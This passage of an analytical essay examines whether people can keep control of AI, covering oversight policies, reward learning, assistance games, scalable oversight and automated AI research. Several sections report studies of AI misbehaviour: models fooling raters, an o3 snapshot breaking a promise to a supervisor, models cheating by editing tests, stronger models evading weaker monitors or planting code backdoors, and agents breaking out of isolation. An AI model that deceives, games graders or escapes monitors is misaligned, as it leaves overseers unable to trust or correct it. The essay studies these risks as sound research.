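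Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, criticized such rules in a 2022 article in *Computer Law & Security Review*. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and compared them with research on how people perform in that role. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and lets officials and vendors shift the blame to the person overseeing it. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting the algorithm.

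The evidence on overrides supports Green's first point well, since people often worsened the answers of a machine that was more accurate than they were. The point is weaker where people have knowledge the machine lacks, as in the bird-identification experiment. His proposal allows for such cases because it would let an agency keep human oversight wherever tests show that it helps. The separate records that van de Sande and colleagues recommend would provide such evidence in hospitals.

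Diplomats have been vaguer about human control. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke quoted in December, was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That wording applies to AI in general, not only to military decisions, and calls for human control rather than involvement.

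Human involvement is a low standard. A commander who chooses a target after an hour with the evidence is involved, and so is an officer who has 20 seconds to veto a computer's choice. Only the commander is likely to meet the timing condition. Even a written agreement would be hard to verify on this point. Inspectors could count the veto buttons, but neither government is likely to let the other watch its officers use them.

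## Do people still set the goals?

People who promise to keep AI under human control assume that the machine works towards aims humans gave it. In 1960 that was true almost by definition, because a programmer wrote down what the computer had to do. Instead of writing down a modern language model's aims in that way, its developers choose what to train it on and what to reward, and any aims it has result from that training.

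### From text to ratings

General assistants are usually trained in three stages, a method that *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) calls dominant. In pretraining, the model learns to predict how a huge collection of text continues. This gives it knowledge and skills but no settled aim, since the text includes lies as well as proofs. In fine-tuning, it learns to imitate examples of good answers. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model's answers are scored, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely.

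People can score answers by comparing them, or a second model can learn to predict people's ratings. A program can score code by running tests on it. An automated process that gives scores is called a grader.

An AI trained to earn good ratings may not do quite what the raters want. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that an answer can fool people into approving it, so training on their approval can reward deception. Rating single answers also discourages the AI from asking questions. If someone asks for a "short" report, a confident two-page guess may score better than asking how short.

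### The coin at the end of the level

A machine can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows this in CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must dodge enemies to reach a coin. The researchers gave a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When they later moved it, the character often ran past it to the end of the level. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin in every training level, so the program couldn't tell from the reward which goal the researchers intended.

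The architect who got a building without windows had stated the wrong criterion. The CoinRun researchers stated the right criterion, but their agent still learned the wrong goal, so Wiener's advice to be sure of the purpose put into a machine is not enough in their case.

More varied training helps. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) scattered the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level during training, and the program could then find them anywhere. But the researchers already knew which wrong goal to rule out. The developer of a language model would have to think of every wrong goal that fits the rewards as well as the intended one.

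Training can also strengthen habits that nobody rewarded. Suppose a model gives eight answers, half of them long, and the grader rewards only correctness. If three of the four correct answers are long, a model trained to imitate those four will write long answers three quarters of the time. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports this effect in a small artificial example. A trait correlated with good answers became more common, although it did not affect the reward, and one correlated with bad answers became rarer.

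Developers can reduce some of a model's unwanted habits by predicting how training will affect them. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a model's habits before reinforcement learning help predict its habits afterwards, but their frequency can change dramatically. The Beam researchers predicted these changes better when they also estimated how much the reward favoured each habit. They then used the predictions to reduce unwanted habits, such as needless formatting, though this works only for habits someone has thought to measure.

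### Models that follow their grader

Almost every reinforcement learning task has a grader, so a model could do well by working out what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, such a model behaves exactly like one that follows the developers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two kinds of model apart by changing what models believed about their graders.

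The researchers generated thousands of fake memos, news articles and style guides, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones; the other version reversed these preferences. If each copy wrote code in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader rather than the leadership. They ran the same comparison with users and, as a control, with invented European laws.

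They applied this to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken during one reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the later snapshots followed the grader more. Their choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

Another experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

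| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to cheat. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. That is encouraging as long as a grader rewards honesty and the model knows it, but it gives little reason to expect honesty when nobody is grading.

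Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. Redwood's version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Its version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

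The o3 result comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the snapshots lacked the safety training that companies normally add before release. Training on the fake documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody checked. The researchers had to adjust their method a great deal before it worked reliably, so finding nothing in a new model wouldn't be very reassuring.

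People chose the grader, which complicates the question of who set the goal. A model that follows the grader against the leadership's wishes is obeying one of the company's decisions and ignoring another. OpenAI could regain some control by changing the grader, but users can't change it. The July 2026 attacks raised the question of whether agents use means that people would allow, and these experiments raise the question of whether agents pursue goals that people would allow.

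### A machine that is unsure what people want

One response is to never give the machine a finished goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) propose this in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which opens with Wiener's 1960 warning about misstated purposes. In their model, now called an assistance game, a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The robot starts with a range of possibilities and narrows them down by watching her. If she makes coffee every morning, for example, the robot should learn that she wants coffee, but it shouldn't come to want coffee itself.

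In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth *θ* to the person and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*, where *θ* is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind.

Suppose *θ* is 0.52, so she very slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot starts by treating all values of *θ* as equally likely. If she ignores the robot, her best choice is to make two paperclips. The robot then infers that *θ* is above 0.5, estimates it as 0.75, the average of the remaining values, and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each item instead, she loses 0.04 on her own items, but the robot can infer that she has almost no preference and make 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her. She therefore does better by teaching the robot her preferences than by ignoring it.

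Assistance games give intervention a second use, because the machine learns something about the goal from every correction. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant for the computer game Minecraft that helps a player build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10<sup>400</sup>. When the assistant made the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the others at that height. A simulated player working alone completed 71 per cent of a house in 200 actions. With the assistant, the same player completed 80 per cent in 158 actions. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant.

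To learn from people's actions, the assistant needs a good model of how people behave. If it assumes that a player breaks blocks only to correct mistakes, it will misread one who is experimenting. The mathematics also assumes that the person's goal is fixed from the start. That holds for a player with a plan, but not for Licklider's scientist, who is still working out what to ask. If talking to an assistant changes what she wants, the theory can't be used to tell whether the assistant helped her or talked her into something.

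Serving several people is harder still. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, warn that people with different preferences may strategically mislead the robot. For example, someone who would like the office slightly warmer has a reason to act as if she were freezing. Fickinger and colleagues study whether pretending can be made inconvenient enough to discourage it, as it might be if she had to wear a coat all day to keep up the act.

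In the version of the game that *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) analyses, a computationally efficient learning method can guarantee only about 63 per cent of the best possible joint result, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

### One question and 780 others

Assistance games need a person whose behaviour shows what she wants. That is little help with a task so large that nobody can do it or judge the result. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. Judging by results would mean waiting ten years for each lesson. Their method, iterated amplification, builds up the judgement from smaller ones:

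1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, such as which design costs less and which serves more people.
2. Copies of the current model answer them.
3. The person combines the answers into one.
4. Training teaches a new model to give that combined answer directly.

The new model then supplies the copies for the next round. At first the copies are useless, so the person can answer only easy questions. Once the model has learned to answer those, she can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and so on.

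Suppose every question splits into five and the splitting goes four levels deep. The original question leads to 5, then 25, then 125 and finally 625 simple questions, for a total of 781 including the original. Each round of training adds only one level, so nobody has to work through them all. The person sees one question and five answers, and the model has learned in earlier rounds to compress the lower levels into those answers.

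People exercise judgement mainly at the 156 questions above the bottom level, where they decide what to ask and how to weigh the replies. For example, a person uses her values to decide whether a cheaper line is worth a longer walk to the station, and her answer shows in how she combines the costs and benefits. Christiano and colleagues say there is no other measure of a good answer. If she never asks how people in wheelchairs would reach the platform, the final comparison may leave them out, even if the copies answer everything else well.

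But the person doesn't make most of these decisions herself. To save labour, a second model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers, and that model produces the training data. The researchers expected the main model to eventually help choose the questions too. Her judgement would still be the standard, but the finished system would contain an imitation of it, learned from the cases she happened to see.

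Errors could also build up. If all 781 answers had to be right and each had an independent 99 per cent chance, the result would be right about once in 2,600 attempts. At 99.99 per cent, it would be right 92 per cent of the time. Real questions can usually be answered correctly despite some errors. For example, one poor cost estimate need not change which design is better.

The experiments used five small puzzles, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. The method learned them almost as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of answers. However, a fixed program split the questions instead of a person. The results show that the training can work, but Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments did not test whether people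 can split up real problems.

Eight years later, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still calls it an open question which tasks can usefully be split. It also observes that methods of this kind "all bottom out in a human whose judgement can fail". For tasks that don't split easily, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes instead that experts say which answers are wrong. For example, a heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease.

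Iterated amplification looks a lot like the older work on augmentation. Its name recalls Ashby's amplifier, the person does what Engelbart called executive work, and each gain helps to produce the next. But Christiano and colleagues do not cite Ashby, Engelbart or Licklider, so the likeness is structural and is not evidence of influence. An important difference is that Engelbart wanted to make the person more capable, whereas iterated amplification produces a more capable model that can work without the person.

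### Overseers weaker than what they oversee

Iterated amplification assumes that the copies are trying to answer the questions. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when a stronger model tries to defeat a weaker overseer. They had language models play four games against each other and used the results to estimate how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows.

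The researchers measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. In an evenly balanced game, a player rated 400 points below the opponent wins about 9 per cent of the time. The researchers' games weren't balanced, so they fitted a separate line for each side to show how much general ability helped it. The table gives their estimates for a 400-point gap.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
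|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector must spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

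These figures include help from intermediate models. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and the researchers calculated the best number of steps. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each have an 80 per cent chance of success give a 64 per cent chance overall. Adding steps helps only when the smaller gaps between models make each check reliable enough to offset the extra chances of failure.

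Some details are more hopeful. Stronger judges did better, and stronger debaters were no better at misleading the judge. In Backdoor Code, stronger models produced working faults more often, but those faults were no harder to spot. Designers could therefore look for forms of oversight in which extra ability helps the overseer more than its opponent.

The percentages don't measure the chance of controlling a real system. The models were told to play villains, and the overseers were other models, so the study didn't measure human judgement. The general ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the answer they prefer, so they reflect popularity as well as ability. Engels and colleagues calculated the results for chains of overseers from their fitted lines, without running the chains. The study is better evidence that a widening gap can defeat oversight than of how often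 it does.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported in October 2026 no documented case of a leading AI company using this kind of oversight method in production.

### Keeping the model without a goal

*Cyborgism* (Kees and Janus, 2023) proposes to avoid the problem by leaving the goals with the person throughout. It was a response to OpenAI's plan to have automated assistants do much of the research on AI safety. Kees and Janus preferred models that had only been pretrained, which they called simulators because they continue any text without steering it towards an outcome. Such models wander off the subject and contradict themselves, but Kees and Janus wanted to keep them that way and have a person supply the direction.

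Their main tool was Loom, a program that displays many possible continuations of a text as branches of a tree. The user picks one, perhaps changes a few words, and asks for more. Janus usually generated only a few continuations before choosing one, but sometimes more than 100, and built one tree of about 10,000 pages. By Ashby's measure, choosing one continuation out of eight is a selection of three bits, so twenty such choices supply 60 bits without the user writing a word. *Cyborgism* describes the user as contributing "bits of optimization mostly through selection". It uses the phrase "intelligence augmentation" but doesn't mention Ashby, Licklider or Engelbart. One reader commented on its resemblance to Engelbart's 1962 report. According to *The Compleat Cybornaut*, participants in two training programmes for safety researchers worked on the idea in 2023.

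Kees and Janus wrote that in such a system "the human is the only one steering". A sympathetic commenter replied that this is false if stated without conditions, because the model also shapes the path between human choices. That seems right, since the user picks one of eight continuations but the model determines which eight she sees. Another commenter thought the most basic objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person is still in control of a system she has become part of.

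Keeping a person involved also limits speed. If she has to do half of the work, she and the model together can never be more than twice as fast as she is alone, even if the model does its half instantly. If she does a tenth, the limit is ten times. Competition therefore favours research groups whose agents don't wait for anyone, because they have no such limit.

The evidence for cyborgism was mostly anecdotal, and Janus admitted that GPT-3 had not helped much directly with safety research. Developers have since spent years removing the weaknesses that Kees and Janus wanted to preserve, and models can now work on a proof for 12 hours.

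Kees and Janus foresaw much of this and compared it to improving a missile. With better fins and sights, a person still does the aiming, but at some point the easiest improvement is a computer that steers the missile towards the target. They also worried that people would be tempted to record how users steer a model and train another model to do the steering. Training a model to imitate the person's choices is part of iterated amplification.

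## What do today's AGI optimists expect people to control?

Kees and Janus wanted people to keep control by becoming part of the system. Thirty years earlier, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) had considered much the same approach in *Technological Singularity* and thought it offered little safety. He used "singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive progress, and he thought nobody could predict events after that. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

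Good had imagined superhuman intelligence as a machine. Vinge thought people might also reach it through computer networks and closer interfaces, which he called intelligence amplification, or IA. He expected this to be much easier than building an AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making a mind. He wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He also suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, five years before Kasparov and Topalov played their match.

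Vinge had hoped that IA would be clearly safer than AI, since people would take part in it. But he worried that amplifying a few individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". People also carry millions of years of "evolutionary baggage" that makes them treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder. Vinge (2005) credited a version of this argument to his friend Mike Gannis, who joked that the only person he would trust to become a god first was himself. Vinge proposed doing the research in public and letting as many people as possible benefit. He still thought IA might help researchers keep up with events and retain some control over them. Vinge (2010) added that extreme IA would be dangerous if it came abruptly, but could also come gradually.

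He was more pessimistic about locking up a superhuman machine. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. If a master looked away for one minute, the prisoner would have what feels like almost two years to plan an escape.

Even in Vinge's best case, in which people become their own successors, those who choose to stay as they are may not keep control. They would be treated kindly, and perhaps given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Someone in that position would give orders and see them carried out, and could not easily tell that she was no longer making the decisions.

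### Users, managers and a machine with limits

Today's optimists expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, to arrive fairly soon and to be good for people. They differ widely on who would be in charge of it.

Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn, expects individual users to be in control. *Superagency* (2025), which he wrote with Greg Beato, argues that AI will let each person do more, and that the gains will multiply as millions of people use it. The book compares a language model to a GPS for information. The comparison is good, but the company that makes the model has a large influence on what users find, just as the maker of a navigation app influences the route. Individual gains can also cancel out. For example, if every applicant for a job uses AI to write a better letter, none of them is more likely to get the job.

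Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes a human role closer to management. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which shares its title with Markoff's book, he imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that outdoes Nobel prizewinners in most fields. Each copy could work on a task for days or weeks and ask for clarification, like a good employee. Managers already direct people who know more than they do, and a manager who doubts one expert can ask another. That check could be less useful in Amodei's datacenter, because the second expert may be a copy of the first.

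Amodei was optimistic about what AI would do for people, but he did not expect them to remain useful partners forever. He thought comparative advantage would keep them in work for a while, and that AI might eventually become so capable and cheap that society would have to reorganise the economy.

His essays have become more cautious since then. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) called it "deeply unclear" whether social and political systems were mature enough for the power they were about to get. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) expected the country of geniuses to arrive if current trends held for just another year or two. By November he wanted laws to slow the most advanced work, though *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called stopping it "both infeasible and undesirable".

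Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants to limit the machine itself. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he proposed systems that far exceed people in particular fields, such as medicine, but stay subordinate and lack broad autonomy. Of the optimists' proposals, his states human authority most clearly and is closest to Engelbart's, because it defines the systems as serving people. It is also the hardest to keep to. Vinge had argued that any rules strict enough to confine a superhuman mind would make it less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous version. Suleyman's limits would last only if his competitors accepted similar ones or customers preferred a limited system.

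OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) states that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. It does not describe how people would exercise that control or specify who would judge whether a developer had met this condition.

### Merging with the machine

Hoffman, Amodei and Suleyman all keep the person and the machine separate, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed joining them in *The Merge* (2017). He reasoned that two species that both want to dominate the planet will conflict, so it would be better to have "one team". He called a merger "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative was for humanity to be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do. Elon Musk had used nearly the same image in 2014.

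Altman thought the merger had already begun because phones tell people what to do, feeds determine how they feel and search engines decide what they think. Taken literally, these are all ways people have lost initiative. He wrote that he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms pushed him to do. If this is an early stage of the merger, it is a poor reason to expect people to keep control in later stages.

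Hudson (2017) objected that a merger assumes the machines "will want to bring us with them". Altman's argument does depend on a similar assumption. A machine capable of competing with people for the planet would have to prefer joining them, or its developers would have to make it prefer that. In the second case, the developers would again face the problem of setting a machine's goals.

Altman's language has softened over the years. In a June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "the merge happens slowly" (quoted in TechRadar), and he expected many people to live much as before while some chose to "plug in". In May 2026 he posted that OpenAI wanted to build tools that "augment and elevate people", "not entities to replace them". The Nation (2026) compared the post with the 2017 essay and suggested that he was trying to calm people worried about their jobs. The two positions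 are compatible if the tools come first and the merger later, but a person using a tool still has her own aims, and it is unclear whose aims would count in a merger.

Altman also has a financial interest in the idea. In January 2026, OpenAI led an investment in Merge Labs, his company for connecting brains to computers. *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026) describes him as a master of selling a prospectus disguised as a prophecy. His financial interest is a reason to examine the argument carefully, though he made it years before the investment.

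Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, partly for the reason Altman gives. At the company's first public presentation in 2019, he said that people risked being left behind even by a benign AI, and that a fast enough connection would let them go along for the ride. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* similarly argues that people will struggle to keep their collective grip on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine". On this view, people lose control because they communicate too slowly, and a faster connection should fix that.

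### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated how fast people produce information. A very good typist makes about ten keystrokes a second. Each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable, which puts her rate at about 10 bits a second. In blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, a champion memorises the starting position, which amounts to about 65 bits, in five or six seconds, or about 12 bits a second. Other skills gave similar results.

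Ten bits a second comes to 4,500 bytes an hour, less data than a small picture on a web page. The senses take in about a billion bits a second, a hundred million times that rate. Zheng and Meister conclude that the limit comes from the brain, which processes slowly and one thing at a time, so a faster connection to the outside would not remove it. They suggested that Musk use a telephone instead of an implant, because they predicted he would communicate through the implant at only about 10 bits a second.

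Early results from brain implants are consistent with this. Neuralink reported in May 2024 that its first patient, who is paralysed, had moved a cursor at 8 bits a second and was trying to beat the company's engineers, who used a mouse. The implant let him do more for himself, but it did not make him faster than someone with a working hand. Vinge expected this in 1993, when he wrote that even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke victims.

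A person needs very little bandwidth to give orders. A veto takes one bit, and choosing one of the architect's 1,048,576 buildings takes 20 bits, or about two seconds of human output. Working out which building to choose takes longer. An implant might register the programmer's decision a fraction of a second sooner, but she would still need half an hour to understand a change she has ten minutes to veto.

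One good reply is that the estimate measures what people do, not everything their brains compute. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argued in 2025 that the figure leaves out the fast, unconscious control of the body, which must handle far more than 10 bits a second. An implant might pick up some of what a person never puts into words, such as a moment of unease about a plan. That could help a machine learn what she wants, as in an assistance game. But the machine would have to interpret the signals, and she could check or correct its interpretation only at her usual speed.

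A stronger reply is that an interface could add to the brain's processing as well as carry messages to it. Vinge, paraphrasing the novelist David Brin, described computers as a possible "neo-neocortex" that supplies the processing power, while the organic part supplies desires and goals. This would move Licklider's division of labour inside one head, so the person would no longer wait for a reply from outside, but the timing problem could remain. If the computer part reached a conclusion in a millisecond, the organic part would still need seconds to decide whether it wanted the result. If the computer part supplied the desires too, the pair would be fast, but it would be hard to say that the original person was in charge.

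It would also be very hard to build. Vinge thought a link through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, but he called adding to the brain's existing paths "vastly more intractable". He suggested growing the connection along with an animal embryo, but that approach would not help adults who are worried about AI now.

Altman's argument is more about motives than speed, so the 10-bit estimate doesn't refute it. But a connection doesn't create a shared purpose. SAGE gave its operators a fast connection, and the Air Force still set the goals.

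### Choosing what to build

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks people can still choose what kind of machines to build, though talk of an inevitable merger hides that choice. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he argues that developers, managers and lawmakers have too much incentive to favor machines that imitate people, and too little to favor ones that let people do new things. The United States, for example, taxes wages more heavily than capital, which rewards firms for replacing employees with machines. He is concerned about power as well as pay. People whose work is indispensable can bargain with employers and in politics, but if machines can do all of that work, the owners of the machines no longer need those people's consent.

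His own research offers a good example of augmentation. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-service agents who received suggested replies from an AI. The agents resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour on average, and novices gained most. The model had learned from recorded conversations, including those of the best agents, and beginners picked up their habits from its replies. But a company that wanted to replace its agents would train a model on the same recordings. Companies that choose augmentation may therefore have to make that choice again every year, as replacing agents gets cheaper.

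Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people to have more time for such choices. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a very capable system can still do little harm if nobody gives it access. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it. Audits, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs would help people do this without watching every step.

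The evidence from 2026 is mixed for Narayanan and Kapoor. Agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face, so restricted permissions can fail, but the remedy was ordinary security work of the kind they recommend. AI also spread through the leading laboratories in months. Those workplaces are unusual because their employees build the tools, can test the results quickly and need no regulator's approval to try them, while hospitals have none of these advantages. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about hospitals and still too relaxed about the laboratories, which set the pace of AI development.

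In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if change is gradual, no machine rebels and no developer makes an obvious mistake. Governments, companies and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. A state needs citizens to pay taxes and staff its offices and army, so it has to keep them reasonably content. If AI did most of the work, the state could tax the companies that run it and use AI as officials and soldiers. Citizens could still vote, but a government would lose much less by ignoring them. Losing control of the economy would also weaken people's control over politics and culture, since companies that had grown rich on AI labour could pay to influence laws and public opinion in their favour.

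Many governments funded by oil rather than by their citizens' work are autocratic, which supports the argument. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast a government's dependence on its citizens' work, which helped create them. But even in Norway, most citizens work and the state still needs police officers willing to obey it.

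This is the most serious challenge to the optimists because it applies even if everything they hope for goes well. Suppose every AI follows its user faithfully. A manager replaces her staff with AI because her competitors are doing so, and a minister lets a model draft the budget because it drafts better than his officials do. Both keep full authority over the AI they use, and neither has decided that people as a whole should have less influence, but their choices reduce it. Hoffman's empowered users and Amodei's managers would both contribute to this loss of influence. Brynjolfsson's policies might slow it by keeping people indispensable for longer.

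### How long might the partnership last?

Licklider guessed that the period of human-computer symbiosis would last 10 to 500 years, a range too wide to disprove. The best current evidence of how long it will last comes from AI research, where companies are trying to automate their own employees' work. If AI can do that work alone, each generation of AI could build the next, a process called "recursive self-improvement" that Good predicted.

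In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave newer figures on how often agents finished the tasks researchers gave them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, covers the same question for code. Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes a separate test by Epoch AI, a research group.

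| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November | Tasks of two to four hours that agents completed unaided | 23% in March, 46% in October |
| OpenAI, November | Success at monitoring training runs | 79% |
| OpenAI, November | Success at writing code that serves models to users | 25% |
| OpenAI, September | Successful tasks of four to eight hours in which a person intervened | More than half |
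| OpenAI, September | Days of agent work for each day of human work | 3.1 |
| Google DeepMind, October | Code changes that needed a person to steer or contribute | About 88% |
| Owen and Bye, October | Best share of a human-designed method's gains that agents matched | 15% |

The agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months. If the odds of success keep growing at that rate, agents will complete about 92 per cent of such tasks in March 2028. Even an automated researcher with that success rate would complete a project of 20 such tasks in a row without a failure only about one time in six. This calculation is not a forecast, because agents that notice and repair their own failures would do better, and progress may speed up or slow down. But it shows why success at tasks that take an afternoon is fairly weak evidence of success at projects that take months.

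The Epoch test came closer to a whole project. A recent paper had described a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Agents that had never seen the paper had to invent a technique that worked as well. They used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and never got more than 15 per cent of the original technique's benefit. The test covered only one technique, and models that proved famous theorems the same autumn can clearly come up with ideas. But unlike a proof, an idea for training has to be tried out, and each trial takes time and money.

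The 88 per cent figure also needs careful reading. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, explains that a change counted as autonomous if a person gave fewer than three rounds of instruction. AI wrote 91.3 per cent of the code changes, but only 11.9 per cent met that standard. The 88 per cent therefore includes changes that a person half rewrote and changes on which she only typed three short corrections. Someone had usually asked for the "autonomous" changes too, so the figure measures how much people intervened and is only weak evidence about authority.

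Google DeepMind reported in an October safety report that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. On 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was using the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is far less than Good had in mind. Both statements can be true if research is getting harder, because AI's help might then be keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Kavukcuoglu also had a new family of models to promote, and the company had reasons to sound calm in its safety report.

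Outsiders can't settle the matter. METR evaluators spent time inside Anthropic, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure.

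OpenAI wrote in September that "people still set our research priorities" and decide whether to scale, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what its agents wrote, but this is only limited evidence of human control, because plans are short. The sentence that commits a company to a new model takes up far less text than the model's code, so an agent could gain a great deal of influence over the plans without changing the fraction much. Even the automated researcher OpenAI is aiming to build by 2028 is supposed to work "under human supervision". If OpenAI meets its target on those terms, the partnership will continue, with people doing less of the research and more of the supervising that Bainbridge thought so difficult.

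Some of the people leading AI development now want to slow it. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. In his November essay, Amodei asked for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to Huxiu, he proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. As a first step, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days.

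The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the promise so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is no substitute for stopping. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a dangerous level. A 14-day wait for each generation would then add 12 weeks in all, and the longer wait that Amodei wants Congress to require would add 12 to 18 months.

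In practice the delay would be shorter, because Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to the newest model, and the previous model can carry on with the research. When OpenAI restricted research with its Astra model for security reasons in August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class experiments fell by 59 per cent in a week, and researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models.
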